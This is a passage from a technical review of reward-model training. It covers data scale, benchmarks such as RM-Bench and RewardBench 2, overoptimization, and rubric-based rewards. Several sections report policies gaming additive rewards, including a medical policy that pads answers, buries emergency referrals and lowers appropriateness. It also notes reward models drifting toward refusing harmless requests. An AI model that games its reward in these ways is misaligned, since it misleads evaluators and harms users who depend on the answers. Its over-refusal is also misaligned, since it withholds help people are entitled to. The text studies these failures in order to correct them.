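Labelling errors weaken that reason. If labellers also choose the wrong response in 10 per cent of pairs at random, 11.6 per cent of pairs contradict the cue, and only about one in six of these is a real exception. More data helps a reward model distinguish the two, because only the real exceptions depend on the question. But even a model that learned the full rule would gain at most 2 percentage points on a test with the same mix of pairs, so the improvement could easily go unnoticed in an average score.

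### Skywork-Reward-V2

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu and colleagues collected 40 million preference pairs from public sources and trained eight reward models, most of them on the 26 million pairs that passed curation. In the first stage, people checked pairs using search engines, other tools, and a guideline that a language model drafted for each pair on what a good answer to the request needs. Language models then labelled more pairs, using similar human-labelled pairs as examples. In each of eight rounds, the researchers found pairs that the current reward model got wrong and added more pairs like them. The second stage automatically filtered the remaining millions of pairs.

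Adding pairs similar to a reward model's mistakes should raise the share of pairs that contradict its shortcuts, so this dataset probably differs from earlier ones in composition as well as size. The second stage may reduce this effect, because it keeps a pair without further checks if the reward model's preference matches the label, and uses language models to get a new judgement only if it doesn't.

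The table shows accuracy on the three splits of RM-Bench and on the precise-instruction part of RewardBench 2, where random guessing scores 25 per cent. All seven reward models were trained on the same 26 million pairs.

| Base model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Precise instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6B | 90.3 | 78.0 | 54.8 | 40.0 |
| Qwen3, 1.7B | 93.0 | 83.4 | 59.7 | 45.0 |
| Qwen3, 4B | 92.1 | 84.7 | 67.9 | 46.2 |
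| Qwen3, 8B | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 | 49.1 |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 91.3 | 79.9 | 57.8 | 45.6 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 91.5 | 84.1 | 67.8 | 45.6 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 | 66.2 |

Larger networks did better on hard pairs, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. The additive model used earlier for RM-Bench gives a rough idea of why. The average lead from correctness rose from about 0.77 in the smallest Qwen3 model to 1.07 in the largest, while the bonus for an elaborate style fell from about 0.59 to 0.44. The larger model recognised correct answers better and relied less on style.

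The choice of base model mattered at least as much as size. At 8 billion parameters, the Llama version scored 16 points higher than the Qwen3 version on hard pairs and 17 points higher on precise instructions. Both gaps are larger than what the Qwen3 models gained from a thirteenfold increase in size. The two versions were trained on the same preference pairs, so the difference must come mainly from what the networks had learned before reward training, which supports the explanation based on pretraining.

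The data mattered too. *DynaCF* reports that ordinary reward models built on Qwen3 scored 41.3 per cent on hard pairs at 4 billion parameters and 49.8 per cent at 8 billion, while the Skywork versions scored 67.9 and 70.1 per cent. In this comparison, better and more plentiful data added 20 to 27 points, and doubling the network's size added 2 to 9. These gains are approximate because other training settings also differed.

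When Liu and colleagues added 12 million uncurated preference pairs in an early version of the dataset, the resulting reward model was no better than the one they started with. But about 290,000 curated pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

A smaller experiment measured how much each part of the human labelling helped. The starting model averaged 71.0 across the benchmarks. Labels from people who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised this to 71.4. Giving the labellers the written guideline and other notes on each pair raised it to 72.1, and the full procedure with outside tools raised it to 74.2. The guideline states what matters for the request, so it may have led to labels that reflect the context better. But the procedure also removed plain mistakes, and the experiment doesn't separate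 the two effects. Some biases survived the process. *One Bias After Another* found that Skywork models of both 0.6 and 8 billion parameters penalise hedged answers.

### Fifteen million forum votes

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, studied scale more directly. They made 15 million preference pairs from votes on StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on them. Each pair appeared only once. During training, they measured the loss on test sets from other sources.

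The effect of more data depended on the kind of test. On answers that were well written but wrong or off topic, the loss fell steadily with more data at every model size. On six tests with verifiable answers, such as maths and code, more data helped only if the model was large enough. The 1.5-billion-parameter model did not improve on any, the 7-billion model improved slightly on two and got worse on some of the hardest, and the 72-billion model improved on all six. On tests based on the preferences of people or of GPT-4, more data brought no lasting improvement at any size.

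The results on length come close to showing that a reward model relies less on a shortcut as its training data grows. On held-out forum pairs where the longer answer had won, the reward model was right 82 per cent of the time very early in training, and its accuracy stayed about the same after that. Where the shorter answer had won, it started at 57 per cent and improved roughly with the logarithm of the number of training pairs. Memorisation cannot explain this improvement, because the test pairs were new. At least some exceptions to "longer is better" therefore follow a rule that a reward model can learn, a possibility that Verhoeven and colleagues' results left open. But the improvement is slow, since each further gain of the same size requires twice as many pairs.

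Wang and colleagues also conclude that the reward models relied too heavily on length at first, because the models' predictions correlated with length more strongly than the labels did. This is weaker evidence than it seems. When a model has learned little else, even a weak preference for length produces a high correlation, as with Singhal and colleagues' WebGPT model. The correlation falls as the model learns other features, so an unbiased learner would also start with a higher correlation than the labels and then show a decline.

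More data made the reward models worse at one interaction, between refusing a request and whether the request is actually harmful. Their loss on harmful requests fell and then levelled off, but their loss on harmless requests that only sound harmful rose late in training, which the researchers interpret as growing caution. The millions of extra pairs came from technical forums, where people rarely answer by refusing, so they probably contained few examples of when a refusal is wrong.

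The 72-billion-parameter model's training loss also dropped suddenly after about 12.6 million pairs, just as the gradient spiked. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model had found a more general representation of preferences. The drop resembles the plateaus and sharp drops in Abbe and colleagues' simulation of networks learning interactions, but it happened once in one run, and nobody identified what the model had learned.

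### Precise instructions

The clearest test of whether scale helps reward models learn interactions is one in which no response feature is good in general. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built such a test in *RewardBench 2* from 160 requests, each with an added constraint such as answering without the letter u. Only one of the four responses to each request meets the constraint. They used a program to verify this, and also checked that meeting the constraint had not spoiled the answer. An emoji after every sentence satisfies one constraint but is useless for another, so a scorer that ignores the prompt should be right about 25 per cent of the time.

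In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) searched the benchmark for surface features that predict which responses are good. A language model proposed patterns, such as "more than three bullet points", and wrote each one as a short test that a computer can run. They kept a pattern if it was associated with the label in one part of the data and again in another. For five parts of the benchmark, the table compares the number of these patterns with the accuracy of a trained reward model and a general language model acting as judge.

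| Part | Patterns found | Example | Skywork-V2-Llama, 8B | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | 163 | Over 300 words (worse) | 98.4 | 80.5 |
| Safety | 61 | An apology (better) | 96.7 | 88.1 |
| Maths | 4 | "Step by step" (better) | 77.6 | 89.8 |
| Factuality | 3 | Section headings (better) | 84.6 | 75.5 |
| Precise instructions | 0 of 95 tried | None | 66.3 | 61.9 |

The trained reward model did best on focus and safety, where surface patterns are plentiful, and worst on precise instructions, where there are none. Gemini 2.5 Pro was also weakest on precise instructions, but it did best on maths, where patterns are scarce. This suggests that surface features account for part of the reward model's high scores on focus and safety, but Ravuru and Srivastava did not test whether any reward model uses the patterns, and the parts also differ in difficulty. They also note that the precise-instruction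 part might contain a surface signal that their patterns cannot express.

Simple cues could help a reward model identify the good response in both the focus and safety parts. In the focus part, one of every four responses is good, but the reported figures imply that about 58 per cent of responses with 300 words or fewer were good. In the safety part, the good response is always the refusal. A reward model could therefore get every item right by adding a fixed bonus for refusing, so a score of 97 per cent does not show that it can distinguish requests that should be refused from those that should not.

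Malik and colleagues also started from two families of language models and trained reward models of two sizes on the same combined data of about 350,000 pairs.

| Base model | Factuality | Maths | Precise instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Instruct, 8B → 70B | 74.3 → 81.3 | 61.7 → 69.9 | 44.4 → 41.9 |
| Tulu 3 SFT, 8B → 70B | 73.3 → 80.8 | 57.9 → 67.8 | 38.8 → 36.9 |

The larger networks were better at facts and maths but no better at precise instructions. Their slightly lower scores on precise instructions mean little, because with 160 prompts each score has a standard error of about 4 points, and the researchers tried fewer training settings at the larger size. The base model's training made more difference. Reward models built on the raw 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scored 36.2 per cent on precise instructions, compared with 44.4 per cent for those built on the version trained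 to follow instructions.

Wang and colleagues got similar results on pairs from IFEval, another test of verifiable instructions, where guessing scores 50 per cent. They trained reward models on three preference datasets of about 7,000, 100,000 and 800,000 pairs. Increasing model size from 7 to 72 billion parameters raised accuracy by 0.4, 3.2 and 2.2 points respectively. Training first on the 15 million forum pairs raised the larger models' accuracy further, but only to between 63.6 and 65.4 per cent.

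The Skywork model built on Llama 3.1 is the main exception, scoring 66.3 per cent on a test where most reward models score below 50. It has 8 billion parameters, so a high score doesn't require a huge network. Its training data can't fully explain the score, because the Qwen3 version, which is similar in size and was trained on the same data, scored about 50. Some constraints are also inherently hard to check.

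### Ambiguities that remain at any sample size

For some interactions, no amount of the usual preference data is enough. If a cue accompanies quality in every training pair, as in Liu, Xiong and colleagues' analysis for *RRM*, many different rewards fit the data equally well, and more such pairs do not distinguish between them.

A second ambiguity arises when preferences depend on something the reward model never receives, such as who the rater is. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2024) call this hidden context in *Distributional Preference Learning*, and prove that ordinary preference learning then ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others. This ranking can differ from a ranking by average benefit.

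Suppose 60 per cent of the people who ask a question prefer a brief answer and 40 per cent prefer a detailed one, and each rater always chooses the answer that suits them. The brief answer wins 60 per cent of comparisons. If it is worth 1 point more than the detailed answer to the majority and 5 points less to the minority, the detailed answer is better on average, because 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 5 = −1.4. If it is worth only half a point less to the minority, the brief answer is better, because 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.4. More data would make the estimate of the 60 per cent more precise, but both cases produce the same comparisons, so a reward model could not learn which answer to favour even from 10 million of them.

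The value of brevity here depends on the reader, so the two features interact, but the input contains no information about the reader. Hidden context like this may help explain why performance on the preference tests in *WorldPM* did not improve with more data. Wang and colleagues suspect this is partly because raters disagree about things like length. When they adjusted statistically for length and formatting, the 72-billion-parameter model did better than the 7-billion-parameter one on most of these tests, though more training data still did not help.

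Conjunctive criteria have a different problem, because an additive scorer can reach 100 per cent accuracy and near-zero loss on strictly ordered pairs without learning the interaction, as in the example of the number and its unit. This holds for any number of requirements, and ten million such pairs would add no more training pressure to learn the interaction than ten thousand would. Tests that involve choosing the best of four responses also fail to detect the missing interaction, since the complete answer still scores highest.

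Detecting the missing interaction requires comparing answers that are equally worthless. The nearest existing test is the "ties" part of RewardBench 2, which uses questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. Part of the score depends on whether the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. Larger networks do much better on this test, with the Skywork models built on Qwen3 improving from 34.0 to 72.9 as they grew. But its ties are between right answers, whereas a test for conjunctive criteria would compare the spread among failing answers with the lead of the answer that meets every requirement. It would detect an additive scorer that gives equal points for each of two requirements, because the spread and the lead would both equal the points for one requirement.

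### Judges that reason before scoring

A standard reward model has to combine all the features of an answer in one pass through the network. A generative judge, also called a generative reward model, writes out an analysis before giving its verdict. It can check the number in one step and the unit in the next, and combine the two findings in words, so in principle it does not need an internal feature for every combination.

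More reasoning makes judges more accurate when they have to work out the answer. Liu and colleagues compare results for OpenAI's o3-mini at three levels of reasoning effort on JudgeBench, a set of difficult response pairs. From the lowest level to the highest, accuracy rose from 69.4 to 89.8 per cent on reasoning problems and from 83.3 to 100 on code, but only from 63.0 to 67.5 on questions of knowledge. A program or a chain of reasoning usually fails if any one step is wrong, so in these areas several conditions must all hold for a response to be correct. But the judge may have improved simply by solving the problem itself and comparing its answer with the responses.

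A reward model can avoid favouring answers for their elaborate style without reasoning first. The Skywork model with 8 billion parameters scored 92.8 per cent on RM-Bench without writing any analysis. RM-R1, a judge with 32 billion parameters, averaged 79.1 per cent when built on an ordinary model and 83.9 per cent when built on one trained to reason.

The judges in Malik and colleagues' comparison varied widely in their scores on precise instructions. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 61.9 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Flash 57.5, above nearly all trained reward models, but Claude Opus 4 scored only 41.9. These models date from 2025, and current reasoning judges are much stronger, so they would probably score higher.

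The small number of prompts also limits newer comparisons. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) tests judges that use written guidance, and uses 100 of the 160 precise-instruction prompts to develop that guidance, which leaves 60 for testing. A score of 60 per cent on those 60 prompts has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) is a larger test of how well judges assess instruction following. It has about 840 instructions, more than half of them from conversations with several turns or a system prompt.

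Ravuru and Srivastava provide more direct evidence about joint conditions. They asked three language models whether a text had a surface feature and checked the answers against a program's. The models were right 97 to 99.5 per cent of the time on simple features, such as the presence of a keyword. On compound conditions, which joined two checks with "and" or involved a negation, accuracy was 84.8 per cent for Qwen3-32B, 71.4 for Gemini Flash and 58.2 for the smaller Gemini Flash Lite. Errors on the separate parts do not seem to explain the drop, because two independent checks that are each right 97 per cent of the time would both be right about 94 per cent of the time. The comparison is rough, because it covers only ten features and the compound conditions were not built from the simple ones. The study also did not vary how much the models reasoned.

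A judge that checks each condition correctly must still combine the results into a score. If it gives half marks to an answer with the right number but the wrong unit, it produces the same additive reward as a network that never learned the interaction.

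## Training a policy against a sum of criteria

An additive scorer can rank ordinary answers well, as in the example of the number and its unit. Training a policy on its scores is a harder test of the scorer, because the policy learns to produce more of whatever scores well, including kinds of answer that were rare when developers checked the scorer.

### Half-credit as an incentive

Suppose a policy gets the number right with probability p₁ and the unit right with probability p₂, independently. On average it earns

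additive reward = −1/4 + p₁/2 + p₂/2

true value = p₁p₂.

If the unit is right 10 per cent of the time, raising p₁, the probability that the number is right, from 0 to 1 adds 0.5 to the additive reward but only 0.1 to the true value. Once the number is always right, raising p₂, the probability that the unit is right, from 0.1 to 1 adds 0.45 to the additive reward and 0.9 to the true value. The additive reward rises at the same rate in both cases, although improving the unit adds far more to the true value.

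This mistake doesn't necessarily make the answers worse. The product p₁p₂ never falls when either probability rises, so improving the number does no harm if the unit gets no worse. The additive reward can also fall only modestly short of a reward for z₁z₂ alone. For example, a policy might start by getting the number right half the time and the unit right 10 per cent of the time, with 5 per cent of its answers fully correct. With a Kullback-Leibler penalty of β = 0.25, the best policy for the additive reward multiplies the odds of getting each right by about 7.4. It gets the number right 88 per cent of the time and the unit 45 per cent, which makes 40 per cent of answers fully correct. A reward for z₁z₂ alone would reach 47 per cent at the same divergence from the starting policy.

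The true value falls when the two requirements compete, such as for space in the answer. Suppose the number is easier to get right, so training moves a policy from p₁ = p₂ = 0.5 to p₁ = 1 and p₂ = 0.1. The additive reward rises from 0.25 to 0.30, while the true value falls from 0.25 to 0.10.

### Paying for the part that can be measured

Economists studied the same problem in employment contracts. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, ask how an employer should pay a worker who has several tasks. One example is a proposal to pay teachers based on their students' test scores. Opponents expected teachers to neglect what the tests don't measure, such as curiosity and creative thinking.

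In the model, a worker divides attention between two tasks, t₁ and t₂, at a personal cost that depends only on the total attention. The employer receives a benefit B(t₁, t₂) and pays a fixed wage plus a bonus of α for each unit of measured performance. Holmstrom and Milgrom apply the model to a builder who renovates a home. The owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time (t₂) but not whether the builder is careful and helpful (t₁). Care is essential, so B(0, t₂) = 0. They prove that the best linear contract then pays no bonus (α = 0).

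The proof assumes that people will do a certain amount of work without a bonus. On a fixed wage, the builder doesn't mind how that work is divided between tasks, so he follows the owner's wishes. If the owner adds any bonus for punctuality, the builder attends only to punctuality, and the finished job is worthless however early it ends.

The condition B(0, t₂) = 0 also holds for an AND criterion, where success on one requirement cannot make up for failure on the other. The parallel is imperfect because an additive reward does measure both requirements. It is closer when one requirement is so hard that rewarding it hardly changes what the policy does. Not training the policy on the additive reward is the equivalent of a fixed wage, and it can be the better choice.

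Their general formula also shows when a sum would be good enough. If both tasks are measurable and risk doesn't matter, the best rate of pay for each task equals its marginal benefit at the resulting effort levels. For a true value of p₁p₂, the weight on the number should be p₂ and the weight on the unit should be p₁, which gives 0.1 and 0.5 when p₁ = 0.5 and p₂ = 0.1. A weighted sum can therefore point a policy in the right direction at any one moment, but its weights have to change as the policy improves. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) cites methods that adapt the weights during training, but describes a plain sum or average as the default for rewards based on rubrics (lists of written criteria).

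### Scores that rise and then fall

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how the true reward changes as a policy optimises an imperfect one. Human labels were too expensive for this, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters supplied the true reward. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of those pairs.

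As optimisation continued, the gold score rose at first and then fell. Let d be the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the starting policy. When the proxy chose the best of n responses, the gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where α and β are fitted constants (this β is unrelated to the weight of the penalty). The score peaks at d = α/2β and is back at its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues proposed the formula after trying values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, with log d in place of d inside the brackets.

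Larger proxy reward models had a smaller β and led to better gold scores. More preference pairs also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 pairs were hardly better than chance. Adding a Kullback-Leibler penalty had the same effect as stopping training early, because it didn't change the gold score at a given distance from the initial policy.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, a proxy may learn to reward length without limit, and optimisation then produces answers so long that more length no longer helps. Under their assumptions, independent noise in the proxy would make the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy's, but not fall. In the AND example, the true value also rises too slowly when the requirements don't compete, and it can fall when they do.

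However, the experiment does not isolate interactions. The gold model and the proxies were reward models with the same architecture, so anything they all missed would not have shown up in the gold score.

Later studies extend these results to newer models. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They derived a different law, which explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variance. Gao and colleagues had found that a 6-billion-parameter policy overoptimised no sooner than one with 1.2 billion. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), which used judges that reason before scoring, reports that larger policies peaked sooner. Quality peaked at around step 130 for an 8-billion-parameter policy, around step 320 for a 4-billion one, and near the end of training for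 smaller policies. The comparison is loose, because Gao and colleagues measured divergence and the newer study counts steps.

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that larger models reduced reward hacking without eliminating it, and that the design of the reward still mattered at 32 billion parameters. This would be expected if part of the error lies in the formula that adds up the criteria. A larger reward model may learn an interaction that a smaller one missed, but a written sum has no term for the interaction, no matter how large the model that judges each criterion.

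### Clinical advice scored by checklist

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) uses medical questions to test a reward that adds up scores on written criteria. Each training question has a rubric of 20 to 30 criteria. A language model judges whether the response meets each one, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met, minus any penalties. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on this reward for 300 steps.

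They evaluated it on HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations, using two scores. "Coverage" is the score on detailed criteria written for each question, the same kind of rubric used in training. "Appropriateness" is the score on criteria that practising physicians agreed on and the researchers kept out of training. One of these criteria is that the response states an emergency referral clearly. Another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, judged both.

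Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. The average response grew from 3,000 to 11,700 characters. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained policy replied with 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which is that the response should not bury the referral in text. Most of the drop in appropriateness came early. In a repeat of the training, it fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 steps.

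Nobody trained a reward model in this experiment. A language model checked each criterion and a formula added up the results. The reward missed combinations of criteria because of that formula, not because a reward model had learned a simplicity bias. The policy may still learn easy behaviour first, but the reward is already higher for that behaviour before training starts. To show this, the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and recorded how each edit changed the reward. The table gives the changes for three rewards, on a scale of 100.

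| Edit to the answer | Weighted sum | Same criteria in joint groups | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a specific item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

The joint groups use the original criteria word for word, but a group earns credit only if the response meets every criterion in it. ProRubric, the paper's proposed method, rewrites each group as a short description. It also adds a failure clause, which cancels the whole group's credit under a condition such as delaying urgent care.

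Under the weighted sum, a policy could gain about 6 points by deleting the most important advice and mentioning one extra item. Grouping removes the reward for the extra item, but none of the three rewards drops much when the key recommendation is deleted. Grouping did not increase this penalty, possibly because a joint reward cannot penalise the loss of one requirement if the answer already fails another in the same group.

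### Length, judge, penalty or formula

The researchers then retrained the policy under many variations of the reward. The table gives the main results for the 4-billion-parameter model.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Mean characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Sum, half the maximum length | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
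| Sum, critical criteria weighted more | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Sum, KL penalty 0.01 | 27.9 | 27.7 | 12,300 |
| Sum, KL penalty 0.04 | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 |
| Same criteria in joint groups | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric, partial credit in each group | 36.3 | 35.1 | 11,500 |
| ProRubric, KL penalty 0.01 | 48.0 | 30.5 | 4,900 |

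Halving the maximum length made the answers 42 per cent shorter but hardly improved appropriateness. This is good evidence that length alone does not explain the fall in appropriateness, though the shortened answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's. A direct penalty on length would add another term to the sum, and such a penalty made answers less accurate in Lamparth and colleagues' experiment.

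The choice of judge doesn't explain the fall either. GPT-5.6-luna, a judge from another model family, gave the untrained model 33.7 for appropriateness and the policy trained on the sum 14.4. Two judges that saw no rubric also preferred the untrained model's answers, one in 66 per cent of the pairs it decided and the other in 94 per cent. DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with physicians' judgements nearly as well as the average physician did (0.62 against 0.65 on a standard measure of agreement), but did worse on complex responses.

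A strong Kullback-Leibler penalty kept the policy close to the untrained model, much as early stopping would. This restored most of the lost appropriateness but removed most of the gain in coverage. ProRubric with a weaker penalty kept more of that gain at about the same level of appropriateness.

Requiring the same criteria jointly raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.9, recovering about a third of the drop caused by training on the sum. ProRubric reached 36.8, still 17 points below the untrained model. An 8-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern, scoring 29.5 after training on the sum, 45.8 after training with ProRubric and 62.5 without training. ProRubric still adds up scores across its two to five groups, so a policy can still increase its reward by adding material. Answers from the policy trained with ProRubric remained more than three times as long as the untrained model's.

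These results are evidence against adding up separately scored criteria, but they don't show that a strict AND is the best replacement. Partial credit within each group worked as well as all-or-nothing credit, and so did a single overall score from a judge that read the whole list. The single-score method doesn't require the judge to treat the criteria as joint requirements.

A rival explanation is that the rubrics left out something important. The researchers tested this by adding to every list a criterion that the response should answer the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. With the weighted sum otherwise unchanged, appropriateness rose to 34.2, almost as much as with joint groups. ProRubric with the extra criterion reached 43.1. The incomplete list seems to account for about as much of the damage as the formula does.

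The effect of training on a sum also varied by subject. On a common set of general criteria, appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. Naming an item without discussing it earned only 1.3 points in writing, compared with 7.3 in medicine, which may explain part of the difference. It cannot explain all of it, because naming an item earned nothing in science, where appropriateness still fell.

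Mild selection by rubric score did not cause this damage. Fine-tuning the same model on a public set of answers, each the highest-scoring of six on the rubric, raised appropriateness to 66.3. The answers may have come from stronger models, so the comparison is only suggestive. But it fits the idea that a flawed reward can work well for selecting among ordinary answers and still make a policy worse when the policy optimises it for hundreds of steps.

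### Making credit depend on the essential part

A reward can also remain a sum, with part of it multiplied by a measure of success on the essential requirement. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a search agent, a language model that looks up information before answering. Its reward was a score for correctness plus a score for basing the answer on retrieved text, minus penalties for excessive, repeated and malformed searches. Between steps 500 and 1,000 of training, the average reward rose to about 0.50, while the share of exactly correct answers fell from about 26.8 to 19.9 per cent.

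Verma then changed the reward to

r = f + f · σ(f) · b,

where f is the correctness score from 0 to 1, b is the sum of the other terms and σ is the same function as in the Bradley-Terry formula. A wrong answer has f = 0 and earns nothing for good search behaviour, while a fully correct one earns 73 per cent of b. The product of f and b is the interaction that the original sum lacked. Verma reports that the agent then stopped gaining reward by getting worse. A version without the product survived training but did worse. The size of the benefit is uncertain, because two evaluations of the final agent gave average accuracies of 31 and 23 per cent.

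*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) applies a similar gate to rubrics. It sets the whole reward to zero if a response scores below 0.5 on any essential criterion or only partly meets two or more of them, so optional criteria cannot offset a serious failure. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) instead draws a graph for each question of how the criteria depend on each other, and reduces the credit for a criterion whose prerequisites are probably unmet. A person or language model must identify these dependencies for every question.

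### Meeting every constraint at once

The difference between averaging criteria and requiring all of them grows with the number of criteria. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested 15 language models on writing tasks with 1 to 12 constraints, such as an exact number of paragraphs or a forbidden letter. Programs checked every constraint, so judge errors didn't affect the results. With eight constraints, the models met 40.7 per cent of them on average, but met all eight in only 5.7 per cent of responses.

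Failures on different constraints were nearly independent, with an average correlation of 0.07. The main exceptions were constraints that depend on the same property, such as the number of sentences. Yet if every constraint were met independently 40.7 per cent of the time, all eight would be met less than 0.1 per cent of the time, far below the observed 5.7 per cent. This gap can arise because the averages combine strong and weak models, and easy and hard constraints. A model that meets each of eight constraints 90 per cent of the time, independently, meets all of them 43 per cent of the time, while one that meets each 40 per cent of the time almost never meets them all. A few strong models can therefore account for most of the successes.

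The two measures can even rank models differently, as these results over all numbers of constraints show.

| Model | Single constraints met | Responses that met all constraints |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 79.8% | 64.2% |
| Claude 4.7 Opus | 67.0% | 49.6% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 46.4% | 12.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42.1% | 39.4% |

Llama scores slightly higher than Gemini when results are averaged over constraints, although Gemini produced about three times as many responses that met every constraint. If a user needs every constraint met, a policy trained on the average would optimise the wrong measure.

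Planning before writing did not help. Keeping the best of five attempts added only one or two to the number of constraints that models could handle at least half the time. Vasileva concludes that models have to become more reliable on each constraint. A joint reward encourages this, but only if the policy sometimes succeeds.

### The price of a joint reward

The main drawback of a joint reward is that it seldom distinguishes between responses. GRPO, the algorithm in the clinical experiments, learns nothing from a group of responses to one prompt if they all receive the same reward. If 5.7 per cent of responses meet every constraint, no response in a group of eight will do so 63 per cent of the time. When ProRubric merged all the criteria for a question into one joint requirement, every response received the same reward in 63 to 66 per cent of groups. Appropriateness was about the same as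 with several groups of criteria (36.9), but coverage fell from 35.0 to 33.5.

The incentive to get better at meeting a single requirement also shrinks. If a policy meets each of k independent requirements half the time, learning to always meet one of them raises the expected joint reward by (1/2)ᵏ, which is 1/32 for five requirements and 1/1,024 for ten. Under a plain average, the same improvement adds 1/10 for five requirements and 1/20 for ten.

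In *TIER*, Kulkarni, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on tasks that require a chain of up to six calls to external tools, where one failed call usually ruins the result. When they rewarded only correct format and a correct final answer, accuracy was 94 per cent on tasks with one call, 1 per cent with two and zero with four or more. Before training, the model never solved a two-call task without examples in its prompt, so training had few successes to reinforce. With three examples it solved 72 per cent of them, which suggests that it was capable of the task.

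Their alternative gives up to 10 points, later rescaled: 1 for a valid format, 3 for correct tool names and inputs, 1 if every call runs and 5 for the right answer. The resulting policy was at least 90 per cent accurate at every length. This reward is largely a sum, and it works because the easier parts are steps towards the right answer. Producing valid calls doesn't take space or attention away from the answer, whereas unrequested medical advice can make the important recommendation harder to find. Even so, Kulkarni and colleagues found that the policy collected the points for valid calls without solving the task when the answer had a lower weight.

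Joint rewards are also more sensitive to a judge's mistakes. Suppose a judge is right about each criterion 95 per cent of the time, with independent errors. An answer that meets every criterion would pass a joint test of five criteria 77 per cent of the time, ten criteria 60 per cent of the time and 25 criteria 28 per cent of the time. Its average score on separate criteria would be 0.95 in each case. Asking for one verdict on the whole group avoids multiplying the errors, but Ravuru and Srivastava's results suggest that language models judge compound conditions less accurately than simple ones. In science, where the criteria ask for derivations and the like, combining them without rewording recovered at most 3.2 points of appropriateness, compared with 7.5 for ProRubric's rewritten groups. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* suggests that the long combined criteria overburdened the judge.

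*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* notes that turning each score into a yes or no produces many ties. Graded scores produce fewer ties, but the gap between a met and an unmet criterion can be larger for some criteria than for others, so criteria assigned equal weights can have unequal effects on the reward.

Verma's gate has a similar limit. If nearly every answer is wrong, f is close to zero and the other terms disappear, so the policy has almost nothing to learn from. For such tasks, Verma advises starting with supervised examples, partial credit or easier questions, and waiting to make the other rewards depend on correctness until the policy sometimes answers correctly.
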